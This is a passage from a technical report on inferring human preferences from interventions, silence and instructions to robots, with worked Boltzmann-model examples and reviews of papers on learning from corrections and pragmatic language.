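| Press the button, or do nothing | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Say "stop" or "slow down", or say nothing | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Say "stop", "slow down" or "left", or say nothing | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The word "left" accounts for nearly all of the difference. An owner who wanted the robot to reach the goal could have used it to steer the robot there, so a robot that assumes the owner considered doing so will conclude that the owner probably didn't want the goal. If the owner just shouted the first word that came to mind, the robot has made the same error as with the wrong plan, with the same probability of 0.87, but this time because it assumed the wrong choice set.

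The larger set of alternatives can also help. Suppose a robot carrying a full cup knows that its owner objects to either its speed or its route, but not which. Either fault carries a penalty of 10. If the speed is the problem, an owner who considered saying "slow down" would say "stop" only 7 or 8% of the time, because slowing down would fix it. If the route is the problem, slowing down wouldn't help, and the same owner would say "stop" 86% of the time. If the robot initially considers the two faults equally likely, hearing "stop" raises the probability that the route is the problem to 0.92. A button press would leave it at 0.50.

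A robot could reasonably treat a sudden shout like a press of the button, and assume the owner chose from a larger vocabulary only when they had time to think about their words. None of the experiments discussed here tests this rule, and the robot would still have to decide how much time is enough.

The word "stop" is also harder to interpret than a press of the button. Someone helping a robot to hang a picture will say "stop" when the frame reaches the right height. This is evidence that the current position is good, and there may be no danger ahead. The two-option model compares staying with going on, so it can represent this if the robot has a feature for the frame's height. But the robot must keep holding the picture, whereas a button that cuts the power might make it let go.

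*Mirror Eyes* (2025) compared two designs of robot eyes, one of which was meant to reveal more about what the robot was attending to. In the study, 33 people watched a robot make mistakes and told it to stop. They stopped errors in the first step after an average of 4.7 seconds with the more revealing eyes and 5.5 seconds with the plainer ones. For errors in the second step, the averages were 14.6 and 15.8 seconds. These differences are small compared with the variation in people's times. The paper notes that to stop an error before it is complete, a person has to interpret the robot's actions or intentions correctly and notice that they conflict with the goal. One person who saw the more revealing eyes said "stop" after only 4.3 seconds although the error was in the second step, nearly ten seconds earlier than anyone who saw the plainer eyes. This person may have mistaken a correct first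 step for an error.

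## Waiting as an alternative to stepping in

An owner who lets a robot carry on for five seconds before shouting "stop" could have shouted earlier, so the silence may be evidence too. The two-option model of stopping treats the shout as a single choice and leaves out the wait.

### A choice at every moment

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over some papers for three moments, then heads for a laptop, where its owner grabs it. At each moment the owner can wait or step in. If p(t) is the probability that they step in at moment t, having waited until then, the probability that they first step in at moment T is

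P(first step in at T) = [1 − p(1)] × [1 − p(2)] × … × [1 − p(T−1)] × p(T)

The last factor comes from the owner's single choice to step in, and the others come from the earlier moments when the owner did not. If the owner never steps in, the robot multiplies the [1 − p(t)] factors for the whole run, so it changes its beliefs even when the run is uninterrupted.

Let p(t) follow the Boltzmann rule with a β of 1, and let stepping in take 2 units of effort from the owner. If the owner minds coffee over the papers, stepping in saves 3 units at each moment, 1 more than it takes, so they do it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. If they don't mind, they step in only by mistake, with probability 0.12. An owner who minds would stay silent for all three moments 2% of the time, and one who doesn't mind would do so 68% of the time. If the robot starts from even odds and the owner stays silent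 throughout, it should give "minds the papers" a probability of 0.03. A robot that considers only the final choice would leave it at 0.50, because the coffee has already passed over the papers by then and they count equally for both options.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* puts every possible stopping time in one choice set. If the person instead chooses repeatedly between waiting and stepping in, they can base each decision on what they have seen so far.

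The robot also needs a grounding for waiting, since an owner who waits can still step in later. Suppose the robot has a 60% chance of failing, a failure is a loss of 10, and stepping in is still a loss of 2. The owner expects to see in a moment whether the robot is failing, in time to prevent it. Waiting then has an expected loss of 1.2 (60% of 2), less than the 2 from stepping in now. A robot that takes waiting to mean "let it finish" will assume that the owner accepted an expected loss of 6 (60% of 10). If the owner doesn't step in during that first moment, this robot gives "failure matters" a probability of 0.02, while a robot that takes waiting to mean "wait and see" gives it 0.44.

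Another assumption is how many times the person chooses between waiting and stepping in. If a robot records ten moments a second and allows a 12% chance of a mistaken intervention at each, the chance of at least one mistake in the first second is 72%. A model with shorter time steps therefore needs a lower probability of stepping in at each one.

### Good enough, or not worth the effort

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, use the person's silence as a constraint on the robot's value function, which estimates how good a situation or action is in the long run. They assume that while the person waits, the robot's behaviour is good enough, so its value must be on the acceptable side of a threshold. An intervention indicates that the situation, the action or both were bad. They tested the method on real and simulated driving with a human expert. The robot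 learned from scratch to avoid collisions, using a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of driving.

Taking silence to mean "good enough" is a weaker claim than taking it to mean "best", because it allows the robot to have acted differently from how the person would have. This reading still assumes that the person would have stepped in if the behaviour had fallen below the threshold.

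Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model why a person might let a fault pass. They give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because the robot could do more damage. They also have to act on a prediction, since they can't see the robot's next action before it happens. The probability that a person steps in, given the action a they would take themselves, is

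P(step in) = Φ(Q(a) − average Q(a′) − c)

Q is the long-run value of an action in the current situation. The average covers the actions a′ that the person expects the robot to take. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The person therefore tends to step in when they expect to do better than the robot by more than c, the effort of taking over.

The choice of c determines how much the robot can learn from silence. Suppose the person's action would be better than the robot's by either 3 units or nothing, with even odds:

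| Effort threshold c | Probability of stepping in if the person would do better by 3 | If they would do no better | Posterior for "better by 3" after one silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.02 | less than 0.001 | 0.49 |

MILE learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, without needing to infer a reward. It assumes the person picks actions by the Boltzmann rule with a β of 1, so the difference between two actions' Q values equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. Korkmaz and Bıyık can therefore replace Q in the formula with the policy. They train one neural network for the policy and another for what the person expects the robot to do, using both the times the person steps in and the times they don't.

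In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat five other methods for learning from interventions. These tests favoured MILE because the simulated people stepped in according to its own formula, with c tuned to keep interventions below 30%. On a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while the other methods tested there struggled to improve.

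Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the formula more directly with 10 people, who took over from the robot arm around 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than a neural network classifier or a rule that always predicted no intervention. Participants had first watched three runs of the robot's initial policy, so they had some idea of what it would do. The formula assumes that this idea is accurate. It also depends only on the current situation, so it can't fully represent someone who waits for the robot to fail in a recoverable way.

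### How a robot's record changes people's patience

A fixed c implies that a person is equally patient with every robot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. They also tested the assumptions that people can tell when a correction is needed and that they trade off precision against physical effort.

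Sixty people each watched a robot arm try to put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push it whenever they liked. The arm was programmed to succeed in 75% of trials for half of the participants and 25% for the others. Its motion was predictable (short and efficient), legible (exaggerated to reveal the target early) or illegible (heading first towards the wrong targets). The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn a bonus for its successes, but it followed a fixed script and everyone received the full bonus.

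People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and wait longer. With legible motion, 16% of the path remained when people corrected the competent robot, compared with 4% for the incompetent one. With predictable motion, the figures were 14% and 5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. People also corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's planned successes, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. A learner that uses the same threshold for both robots would therefore misinterpret some of the cases where people don't step in.

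The paper's figures for missed corrections are inconsistent. It reports that people failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's planned failures and 2.8% of the competent robot's. It also reports that planned failures made up 4.1% of the uncorrected trials for the incompetent robot and 7.1% for the competent one. But each person with the incompetent robot saw about 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes. If they missed 11.3% of the failures, or about five, then failures would make up at least a quarter of their uncorrected trials, not 4.1%.

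The numbers do fit if the paper swapped the two measures. If a person missed 4.1% of the incompetent robot's failures, about 11% of the uncorrected trials would be failures. For the competent robot, missing 7.1% would give about 2.6%. These are close to the reported 11.3% and 2.8%.

Exchanging the figures would reverse the paper's conclusion that people overlook more failures by an incompetent robot, and undermine its advice to be more cautious about treating silence as approval when the robot is competent. People would miss a larger share of the competent robot's failures, as the researchers originally predicted, but their silence would still be better evidence of success for the competent robot than for the incompetent one. Because the competent robot planned so few failures, only 2.8% of its uncorrected trials would have failed, compared with 11.3% for the incompetent robot.

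Legibility had no significant effect on how well people predicted failure, though each of the six groups had only 10 people. The evidence for a trade-off between effort and precision is also weak. Corrections that took more effort tended to be more precise, but the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.18.

### Comparing the moments around a correction

Two later papers use a larger dataset from this experiment, described as covering 120 people. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a model to predict whether and when people would correct the arm in this dataset, which contains 7,435 trials and 3,585 corrections. The model used seven features of the arm's motion, such as whether the arm was heading straight for the goal, and predicted corrections better than a model that used only path efficiency, the usual basis for a Boltzmann model of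 interventions. Removing distance to the goal from the model's inputs improved many of the predictions, perhaps because people pay more attention to how a robot is moving than to how far it has to go.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people's decisions depend on the robot's history as well as its current state. But the simpler model was also given the history, so the comparison mainly shows that efficiency alone isn't enough to account for these decisions.

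Timing also helped the robot infer the goal when a correction had just begun. For corrections in the first 90% of the path, the robot did better when it combined the timing with where the person took hold of the gripper and how they first moved it than when it used either source alone. For corrections along the whole path, position and movement worked better without the timing. Timing added nothing once the person had let go, because they usually released the gripper very close to the hole.

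Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use the 876 corrections from the first 90% of the path. About three-quarters of the corrections therefore came in the last tenth, after people had let the arm do most of the task. Wang and Fitzgerald don't treat this waiting as approval. The method assumes only that some moments were better than others, and trains a value function, V, to fit these comparisons. The probability that moment a is better than moment b is

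P(a better than b) = Φ([V(a) − V(b)] / σ)

where σ sets how noisy the comparisons are.

One set of comparisons covers what happened after the person stepped in. The corrected path should have a higher value than the path the robot had planned. Wang and Fitzgerald compare the two paths either by their average values or at 30 pairs of matching points. Neither method assumes that the person's path was the best possible.

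The other set covers the time before the person stepped in, and the researchers test two hypotheses about it. In the first, the value falls steadily until the person acts, as it might if people monitor a robot continuously and step in once its errors build up. In the second, the value rises to a peak and then drops, as when a robot arm starts well and then turns towards the wrong hole. Nobody observes the peak, so the program alternates between estimating where it was and refitting the value function.

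For each hypothesis, the program can compare every moment with the next one or with all the others. Comparing neighbouring moments gave better estimates of the goal under both hypotheses. The table shows results from the stage at which the researchers chose the settings, with neural networks as value functions and neighbouring moments for the two hypotheses:

| What the value function learned from | Error in inferring the goal (KL divergence) | Error in forecasting the correction |
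|---|---|---|
| Corrected path against planned path, on average | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| Corrected path against planned path, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| Steady decline before the correction | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Peak and drop before the correction | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

The KL divergence measures how far the robot's probabilities are from a target centred on the right goal, where zero is a perfect match. Linear value functions did much worse, with divergences between 1.6 and 2.9.

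Wang and Fitzgerald then combined the point-by-point comparison with steady decline, keeping a separate value function for each. In the final tests, the combination inferred the goal best on average, and steady decline predicted the correction best. The combination didn't differ significantly from the better of its two parts on either task.

It did beat an adapted version of MILE on both (p < .001). The adaptation learns one value function for what the person wants and another for what they expect from the robot. It treats every moment before the correction as a decision not to step in. To estimate what the person expected, it compares each position with randomly sampled positions the same distance from the previous one, so the estimate depends on an assumed set of alternatives. The original MILE learns a policy and uses runs without intervention, so this result doesn't show that the original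 would do worse at the task it was designed for.

Shuffling the order of the learned values made the forecasts worse for five of the six models. This is better evidence that history matters than the earlier comparison of features. The combined method did about as well on people whose corrections it hadn't seen in training, but the adapted MILE got worse at inferring their goals.

These results favor a steady decline over a peak followed by a drop, but only as a way of training this kind of model. The training rewards value functions for identifying the known goal, so a good score doesn't establish that people's opinion of the robot fell from the first moment. In *Q-OIL*, the robot made slower progress just before a takeover than at other times. That could fit either pattern, because a stalled robot might seem worse with every second, or it might have seemed fine until it stalled.

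The program also had access to the correct goal and made forecasts only for trials in which a correction was coming, advantages that a working robot wouldn't have. The forecasts therefore covered how long a person would wait, but not whether they would step in at all. Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the learned values to control a robot.

### When silence isn't approval

In the example with the papers, the robot became almost certain that its owner didn't mind because it assumed the owner was watching. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the owner left the room before the run began:

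| Silent moments over the papers | Posterior for "minds the papers" if the owner is certainly watching | With a 20% chance that nobody is watching | Posterior for "nobody is watching" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 10 | less than 0.0001 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

If the owner is away, all the silences have the same cause, so the robot can't treat each one as separate evidence. Over ten moments, an owner who was watching would probably have stepped in by mistake at least once, so ten silences in a row suggest that nobody is there. This leaves the robot less sure about the papers than it was after three. A robot that could detect whether its owner was looking would learn more from a few watched moments than from a long period when nobody was watching.

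Slow reactions cause a smaller error, but it affects the most important moments. If a person takes a second to react and the robot records ten moments a second, the robot will already be doing something wrong in about ten of the silent moments before each intervention. A method that counts every silence as "good enough" will label the behaviour the person was about to stop as acceptable. It could avoid this by leaving out the last second before each intervention. The steady-decline method is less vulnerable because it ranks those moments below all the earlier ones.

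People may also be unable to see what the robot plans to do. While an arm follows a path that could lead to either the red hole or the blue one, a person who wants red and a person who wants blue are equally likely to wait. Waiting is evidence about the person's goal only after the two paths separate and the person can see that they have. Even then, trust can delay an intervention, because someone who expects the arm to correct itself may wait until it is too late.

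The same problems apply to AI coding agents, programs that write and run code in many steps on a user's behalf. Suppose one agent makes a mistake in 5% of its turns, and its users watch every turn and interrupt every mistake. Another makes a mistake in 10% of its turns, but its users watch only half the turns and interrupt every mistake they see. Users interrupt both agents in about 5% of turns, although the second is wrong twice as often. So to interpret an interruption rate, a developer needs to know how much of the work users were watching. Users who have told the agent to run commands without asking may not know that a particular step took place.

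A user who is watching may let a mistake pass because reviewing the finished code and undoing the changes is easier than stepping in. The agent therefore shouldn't infer from the user's silence that they liked each edit. Silence before an irreversible step, such as deleting the only copy of a database, is stronger evidence of consent, but only if the agent announced the step and the user had time to read the announcement.

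## Spoken and written instructions

An owner who can talk to a robot can tell it, "Do not go into the water," before it makes a mistake. Jeon and colleagues point out that the robot can obey by never moving, although an owner who wanted that would presumably have said so. To infer that it should move, the robot has to consider what else the owner could have said.

### Literal and pragmatic readings

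Jeon and colleagues write Λ for the owner's choice set of utterances, and G(λ) for the trajectories consistent with an utterance λ. Since their grounding makes each of those trajectories equally likely, the Boltzmann rule becomes

P(λ | r) = exp(β · average of r over G(λ)) / Σ exp(β · average of r over G(λ′))

where the sum runs over every utterance λ′ in Λ.

A robot that interprets an instruction literally uses only G(λ), so it accepts any trajectory that fits the words, including standing still. A robot that interprets it pragmatically also uses the denominator to infer which wishes would have led the owner to choose this sentence over the others. People do this all the time. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Alice says she ate some of the cookies. This would be true if she had eaten all of them, but Bob infers that she didn't,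 because "all" would have been more precise.

### The water example in numbers

Suppose the robot can stay still, go round the water to the goal, or go through the water to the goal. The owner either wants it to reach the goal and dislikes water, or wants it to keep still. The robot initially assigns equal probability to these two possibilities, and β is 2.

| Path | Reward if the owner wants the goal | Reward if the owner wants stillness |
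|---|---|---|
| Still | 0 | 1 |
| Round | 1 | 0 |
| Through | −2 | 0 |

The owner can say three things. For each one, the robot averages the rewards of the consistent paths, multiplies by β and takes the exponential:

| Utterance | Consistent paths | Average if goal | exp(2 × average) | Average if stillness | exp(2 × average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not into the water" | Still, round | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.5 | 2.72 |
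| "Stay where you are" | Still | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7.39 |
| "Go to the goal" | Round, through | −0.5 | 0.37 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 4.09 | | 11.11 |

An owner who wants the goal says "not into the water" with probability 2.72/4.09, or 0.665. An owner who wants stillness says it with probability 2.72/11.11, or 0.245. The posterior probability that the owner wants the goal is therefore 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.245), or 0.73.

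The sentence has the same average reward under both wishes, so by itself it isn't evidence for either. All the evidence comes from the other sentences the owner could have said. In particular, an owner who wanted stillness could have said a much better one.

If the robot leaves "stay where you are" out of the set, the totals fall to 3.09 and 3.72. The probabilities of "not into the water" become 0.881 and 0.731, and the posterior for "wants the goal" drops to 0.55.

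Suppose the robot keeps all three utterances and adds "go round the water to the goal", which is consistent with only one path. That path is worth 1 to an owner who wants the goal and 0 to one who wants stillness, so the totals rise by 7.39 and 1, to 11.48 and 12.11. The probabilities become 0.237 and 0.225, and the posterior is 0.51. The robot learns almost nothing from the sentence it heard, because either kind of owner could have said something better.

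In all three cases, going round has a higher expected reward than standing still, though sometimes only slightly, so the robot would set off. If the robot had started with a probability of 0.55 for "wants stillness", it would go round with the three-utterance set but stand still with the four-utterance set.

### Is this the rational speech acts model?

The rational speech acts model is a standard account of pragmatic reasoning in cognitive science. It begins with an imaginary literal listener, who guesses the speaker's meaning from the dictionary sense of the words. The speaker chooses words that would lead this listener to the right meaning, and the real listener works backwards from the words. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)^2*, give the speaker's formula as

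P(u | m) ∝ L(m | u)^α × P(u)

Here L(m | u) is the probability that the literal listener guesses meaning m from utterance u, α, like β, measures the speaker's rationality, and P(u) is the prior probability of the utterance in that context. The sign ∝ means the model rescales the right-hand side so that it sums to one over the set of utterances.

Jeon and colleagues claim that their model of language is equivalent to this one. Since L^α equals exp(α ln L), both formulas do describe a Boltzmann choice among utterances. But Jeon and colleagues' speaker tries to maximise the average reward of what the robot might do, while the speaker above tries to be understood. The two formulas become identical if:

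- the speaker maximises the listener's average reward instead of the listener's understanding;
- the literal listener picks at random, with equal chances, from the trajectories that fit the words;
- every utterance has the same prior probability, so P(u) cancels;
- both models use the same set of utterances, and α equals β.

The claim is fair if it is about the whole family of such models. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) notes that the framework lets the speaker maximise any utility function. But the claim fails for the usual version, where the formulas agree only if β times the average reward and α ln L + ln P(u) differ by the same constant for every utterance. A single false utterance in the set prevents this, because L is then zero and ln L is minus infinity, while the average rewards are finite.

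The water example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the speaker who wants to be understood has one path in mind, either "round" or "still", and α is 2. In either case, the literal listener who hears "Not into the water" has a 50% chance of guessing the right path.

| Set of utterances | Posterior for the goal if the speaker maximises reward | Posterior for the goal if the speaker wants to be understood |
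|---|---|---|
| The original three | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Without "stay where you are" | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| With "go round the water to the goal" | 0.51 | 0.45 |

With the original set of instructions, the two models nearly agree. Without "stay where you are", they lead to opposite conclusions about what "not into the water" means. It is then the only thing a truthful owner who wants the robot to stay still can say, so the truthful model treats it as a sign of wanting stillness. A reward-maximising owner who wants stillness might say "go to the goal" even though it is untrue, because it loses them little reward. The reward-maximising model also takes into account that "go to the goal" could send the robot through the water, which an owner who wants the goal would hate, while the truthful model treats that path as just a wrong guess.

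Unlike either of these speakers, people sometimes say false things on purpose. An owner who sees a robot rolling towards a pond might say, "Lovely day for a swim." Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues prove that the standard model can't recognise irony, because it gives zero probability to any reading that the literal words rule out. They add a variable for the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as irony or exaggeration. Each strategy has its own rule for what the words can mean, and the listener averages over the strategies. On existing data about ironic remarks on the weather and exaggerated prices, this matched people's interpretations as well as or better than earlier models that had to model the speaker's emotions. In this report's terms, the added variable changes the grounding but not the choice set.

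### Vague instructions and absurd paths

"Not into the water" allows far more than two paths. A robot could stay dry while spinning on the spot, leaving the house or knocking over a vase. If the robot averages the outcomes of all the paths a vague instruction allows, the result will be very bad, and the robot will infer that a sensible owner would rarely give such an instruction.

The example could include one more path, on which the robot wanders off, stays dry and breaks a vase. Either kind of owner would value this path at −5. "Not into the water" would then average (0 + 1 − 5)/3, or −1.33, whether the owner wants the goal or stillness. To an owner who wants the goal, having the robot stand still would therefore look safer than giving this instruction.

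| How the robot grounds "not into the water" | Probability that an owner who wants the goal says it | Posterior for "wants the goal" after "not into the water" | Posterior for "wants stillness" after "stay where you are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still or round, equally likely | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Still, round or vase, equally likely | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| The same, but the vase path is 1% as likely as each of the others | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

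Because the average includes the vase, the robot expects that an owner who wants it at the goal will say "stay where you are" 70% of the time, to protect the vase. When the owner does say "stay where you are", the robot is much less sure than it should be that they mean it, because it grounded a different sentence wrongly.

A real owner gives the vague instruction because they trust the robot not to do anything ridiculous. The repair in the last row replaces the uniform distribution with one that reflects what the owner thinks the robot is likely to do. The rational speech acts model can already accommodate this, since its literal listener starts from a prior over meanings in the context. Jeon and colleagues also allow other distributions, and they use a narrower one in their example of an instruction to avoid a rug, where they average only over paths that run from start to goal without touching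 the rug.

That restriction excludes vases and aimless wandering, but it also excludes standing still. If "not into the water" can mean only the path around it, the posterior probability that the person wants the goal rises to 0.89. Some of that confidence comes from the robot assuming that the person wants the goal, which is what it was trying to find out.

A robot also undervalues vague instructions if it doesn't account for the owner's ability to speak again. *PleaSQLarify* (2026), a system for querying databases in ordinary language, draws on research by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs on how people refer to things. Speakers often start with a short, general description and add detail only if the listener needs it, because this takes less effort overall. In the water example, "go to the goal" averages −0.5 for an owner who wants the goal. If the owner can wait to see which way the robot turns,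 and add "round the water" when necessary for an effort of 0.2, the average rises to (1 + 0.8)/2, or 0.9, almost as good as naming the whole route at the start.

### Paraphrases, long sentences, silence and unknown words

The robot also has to decide what counts as a separate utterance. Adding "don't move", which means the same as "stay where you are", to the original set raises the posterior for "wants the goal" from 0.73 to 0.78. Adding "keep out of the water" instead lowers it to 0.67. Neither addition really changes the owner's options, so a robot would do better to group sentences by meaning before comparing them.

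Grouping paraphrases loses information, though, because people don't choose between them at random. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) describes how listeners take an unusual wording as a sign of an unusual situation. An owner who says "get yourself to the goal somehow" may be hinting that the normal route is blocked. In Jeon and colleagues' model, two sentences that fit exactly the same trajectories have the same average reward whatever the owner wants, so the model can't infer anything from the owner's choice between them.

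Longer sentences take more effort, which the basic formula ignores. "Go round the water to the goal" has seven words, and the other three utterances have four each. If each word takes 0.2 units of effort, the extra three words subtract 0.6 from the value of the long sentence. The posterior with all four utterances then rises from 0.51 to 0.64, because the owner may have avoided the clearest sentence to save effort. If each word took more effort, the posterior would be closer to 0.73, its value before the robot added the long sentence.

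Word count is only a rough measure of effort, because choosing what to say also takes effort. When Sumers and colleagues built a menu of messages for an experiment, they cut the number of descriptions from 30 to 16 because they reasoned that picking one of 30 would be harder than picking one of the nine instructions. A person speaking freely also has to search for words, and may settle for the first sentence that comes to mind.

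The owner could also have said nothing, and what that stands for depends on what the robot was doing. Leaving effort aside, adding silence to the original three utterances gives these results:

| What the robot would have done if the owner had kept quiet | Posterior for "wants the goal" after "not into the water" |
|---|---|
| Gone through the water | 0.75 |
| Gone round the water | 0.51 |
| Stayed still | 0.78 |

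In the middle row, an owner who wanted the goal could have got it by staying silent, so speaking is evidence that they didn't want it. As with the off switch, though, the robot should treat silence as a choice of the path the owner expected it to take, which may not be the one it had planned.

Finally, the speaker may not know a phrase that the robot includes in the set. Suppose a guest who speaks little English has never learned the phrase "stay where you are". The actual set then has two utterances, and the robot should be 55% sure that the guest wants it to reach the goal, but a robot that assumes all three will be 73% sure. If the missing phrase is "go round the water to the goal", the robot will be too unsure, at 51% instead of 73%.

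If the robot assigns a 50% probability to the guest knowing "stay where you are", it can average the probabilities of the sentence under the two sets, which gives a posterior of 0.61. The same problem arises with fluent speakers when a device accepts only certain commands. An owner who doesn't know that their robot understands "stay" won't say it to the robot, even if they know the word well.

### Asking for a flight

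Lin and colleagues tested this kind of inference on sentences that people wrote themselves. They paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, in a game about booking flights. One player was the customer and the other was the assistant. The customer had a secret weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops.

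In each round, both players saw three flights. The customer began by describing the one they wanted. In later rounds, the assistant could choose a flight without help or ask for another description. A correct choice earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking for help lost 20, so customers had a reason to reveal preferences that would be useful later. The 813 games produced 2,568 utterances. Some customers wrote things like "i like the flight that is $64", which identifies a flight but doesn't explain why they want it. Others listed most of their preferences.

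The model assumes that, with probability ½, a customer picks the best of the three flights and then chooses words that would lead a listener to it. Otherwise, the customer chooses words that describe their weights directly. The three flights on the screen are an explicit choice set. The choice set for words is implicit, and Lin and colleagues filled it with short utterances from the training data that contained no digits. When a customer writes "the cheaper the better", the model therefore doesn't include "i like the flight that is $64" among the things they could have written, although another customer did write it.

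To measure what the model had learned, they used the inferred weights to choose one flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three, and counted how often it was the best one under the true weights. A random choice would be right a third of the time.

| What the learner assumes the words describe | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| The flight only | 52.8% |
| The customer's preferences only | 57.8% |
| Either | 59.1% |

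For comparison, a learner given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the others scored 60.2%. The gain from combining the two readings is small but statistically significant. Lin and colleagues also tried switching to whichever single reading worked better in each round, which requires information a real assistant wouldn't have. This scored 62.9%, so the combined model often misidentified the kind of sentence it was given. For example, "I like the cheap jetblue flight" could express a fondness for the airline or just identify the flight.

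Another comparison is more relevant to the choice set. Two simpler learners inferred the weights directly from the words, without calculating how likely the customer was to use those words instead of others. They scored 53.6% and 52.7%. The paper compares these scores with the full model's 59.1%, but it describes the two learners as variants of the preference-only model, which scored 57.8%. Compared with that model, considering alternative utterances adds about 4 or 5 percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that even a rough set of alternatives is better than none. Lin and colleagues didn't report how the results change with a different set.

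Grounding errors also reduced the full model's lead over the preferences-only model. The part of the model that links words to flights identified the right flight 74% of the time. When the researchers skipped every round in which it was wrong, the lead after six utterances grew from 2 to 6 percentage points.

These results probably make the method look slightly better than it is. Lin and colleagues held out the 91 highest-scoring games for evaluation, and in those games the players had understood each other best. The customers were also given made-up preferences, so they knew their own weights exactly, while few real travellers do.

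### Instructions and descriptions

The flight model fixes in advance how much a speaker cares about the next choice compared with later ones. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) lets this vary. It likens speaking to a machine to writing its reward function. In both cases, a person chooses words or a reward function that will make the machine behave well, and the machine can treat that choice as evidence of what the person really wants.

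Their example is a guide who helps someone to pick mushrooms. The guide can see the patch the listener is about to visit, but not the ones after it. If the listener will visit H patches in total, an utterance is worth

(1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in future patches

The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue is worth −2". A literal listener follows an instruction if that mushroom is there, and otherwise picks at random. The listener uses a description wherever the feature appears. An utterance therefore stands for everything the listener will do after hearing it, including in places the guide can't see.

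The set contained nine instructions and 30 descriptions, which paired each of six features with each of five possible values. In simulations over all 84 possible patches of three mushrooms, guides with H = 1 often gave instructions, while guides with H above 2 gave only descriptions. When the guide considered only the present patch but the listener assumed a longer horizon, the listener inferred too much from the words and did worse than one that took them literally. A listener that inferred the horizon together with the reward avoided this.

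In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues repeated the exercise with people. They recruited 119 participants and kept the 99 who passed the checks. Each participant chose messages from drop-down menus to advise 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 utterances. The tourists would visit one, two or four patches. As the model predicts, participants favoured instructions for tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions for the rest.

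The researchers then gave the messages to several simulated listeners and measured the average reward each would earn in future patches. The literal listener earned 0.79. Two pragmatic listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91, one that was given the true horizon earned 0.93, and one that inferred it earned 0.94. The difference between the last two is tiny but significant, and the researchers attribute it to participants not following the theory perfectly even when the experiment set their horizon.

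The menus make this a clean test of pragmatic inference, because the learner considered exactly the utterances that people could choose from. The study therefore didn't test what happens when the two sets differ. The results also showed a fault in the speaker model. A guide who cares only about the listener's reward should sometimes exaggerate, for instance by saying that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1, so that the listener follows the advice more firmly. Participants regularly chose the true value instead. This suggests that people care about being truthful as well as useful, and that the best model of an owner may lie between the two columns in the earlier comparison of speakers.

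### Alternatives from a language model

A drop-down menu makes the choice set known by limiting a person to the listed instructions. For people who can say anything, recent work uses language models to suggest what else they might have said.

SAGE, a framework by Tsvilodub and colleagues, has three kinds of module. Proposers and evaluators are both language models. Proposers generate alternative sentences or meanings, and evaluators assess properties such as whether a sentence is true of a situation or how complex it is. Selectors apply fixed rules taken from a theory of communication. One test is a game in which a speaker must describe one item so that a listener can distinguish it from others. The proposer generates descriptions, and the evaluator checks which items each one fits. If none fits only the target, the system adds detail to the best ones and tries again, up to five times.

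The language models used as proposers reliably produced suitable alternatives. Those used as evaluators were less reliable, and did better with intuitive judgements than with the technical ones that linguistic theories require. If this carries over to robots, language models may be more useful for listing what an owner could have said than for scoring each sentence. But the studies tested whether the system could describe things and work out what speakers meant, not whether it could infer a reward function from an instruction.

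A set of alternatives generated by a language model also reflects what a fluent writer might say. The guest with little English and an owner who is busy cooking have fewer options. The model could account for such facts if given them, but by default it will tend to overestimate how many alternatives the speaker considered.

*PragReST* (2026) trains a language model to interpret a remark by reasoning about what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. The model generates its own training problems and, in the reinforcement learning stage, also grades its own answers. It generates the alternatives for each remark rather than drawing them from a fixed set, which makes the method flexible. But if the model wrongly predicts that people would say "stay where you are", it might build that error into the problems and then grade answers based on it as correct.

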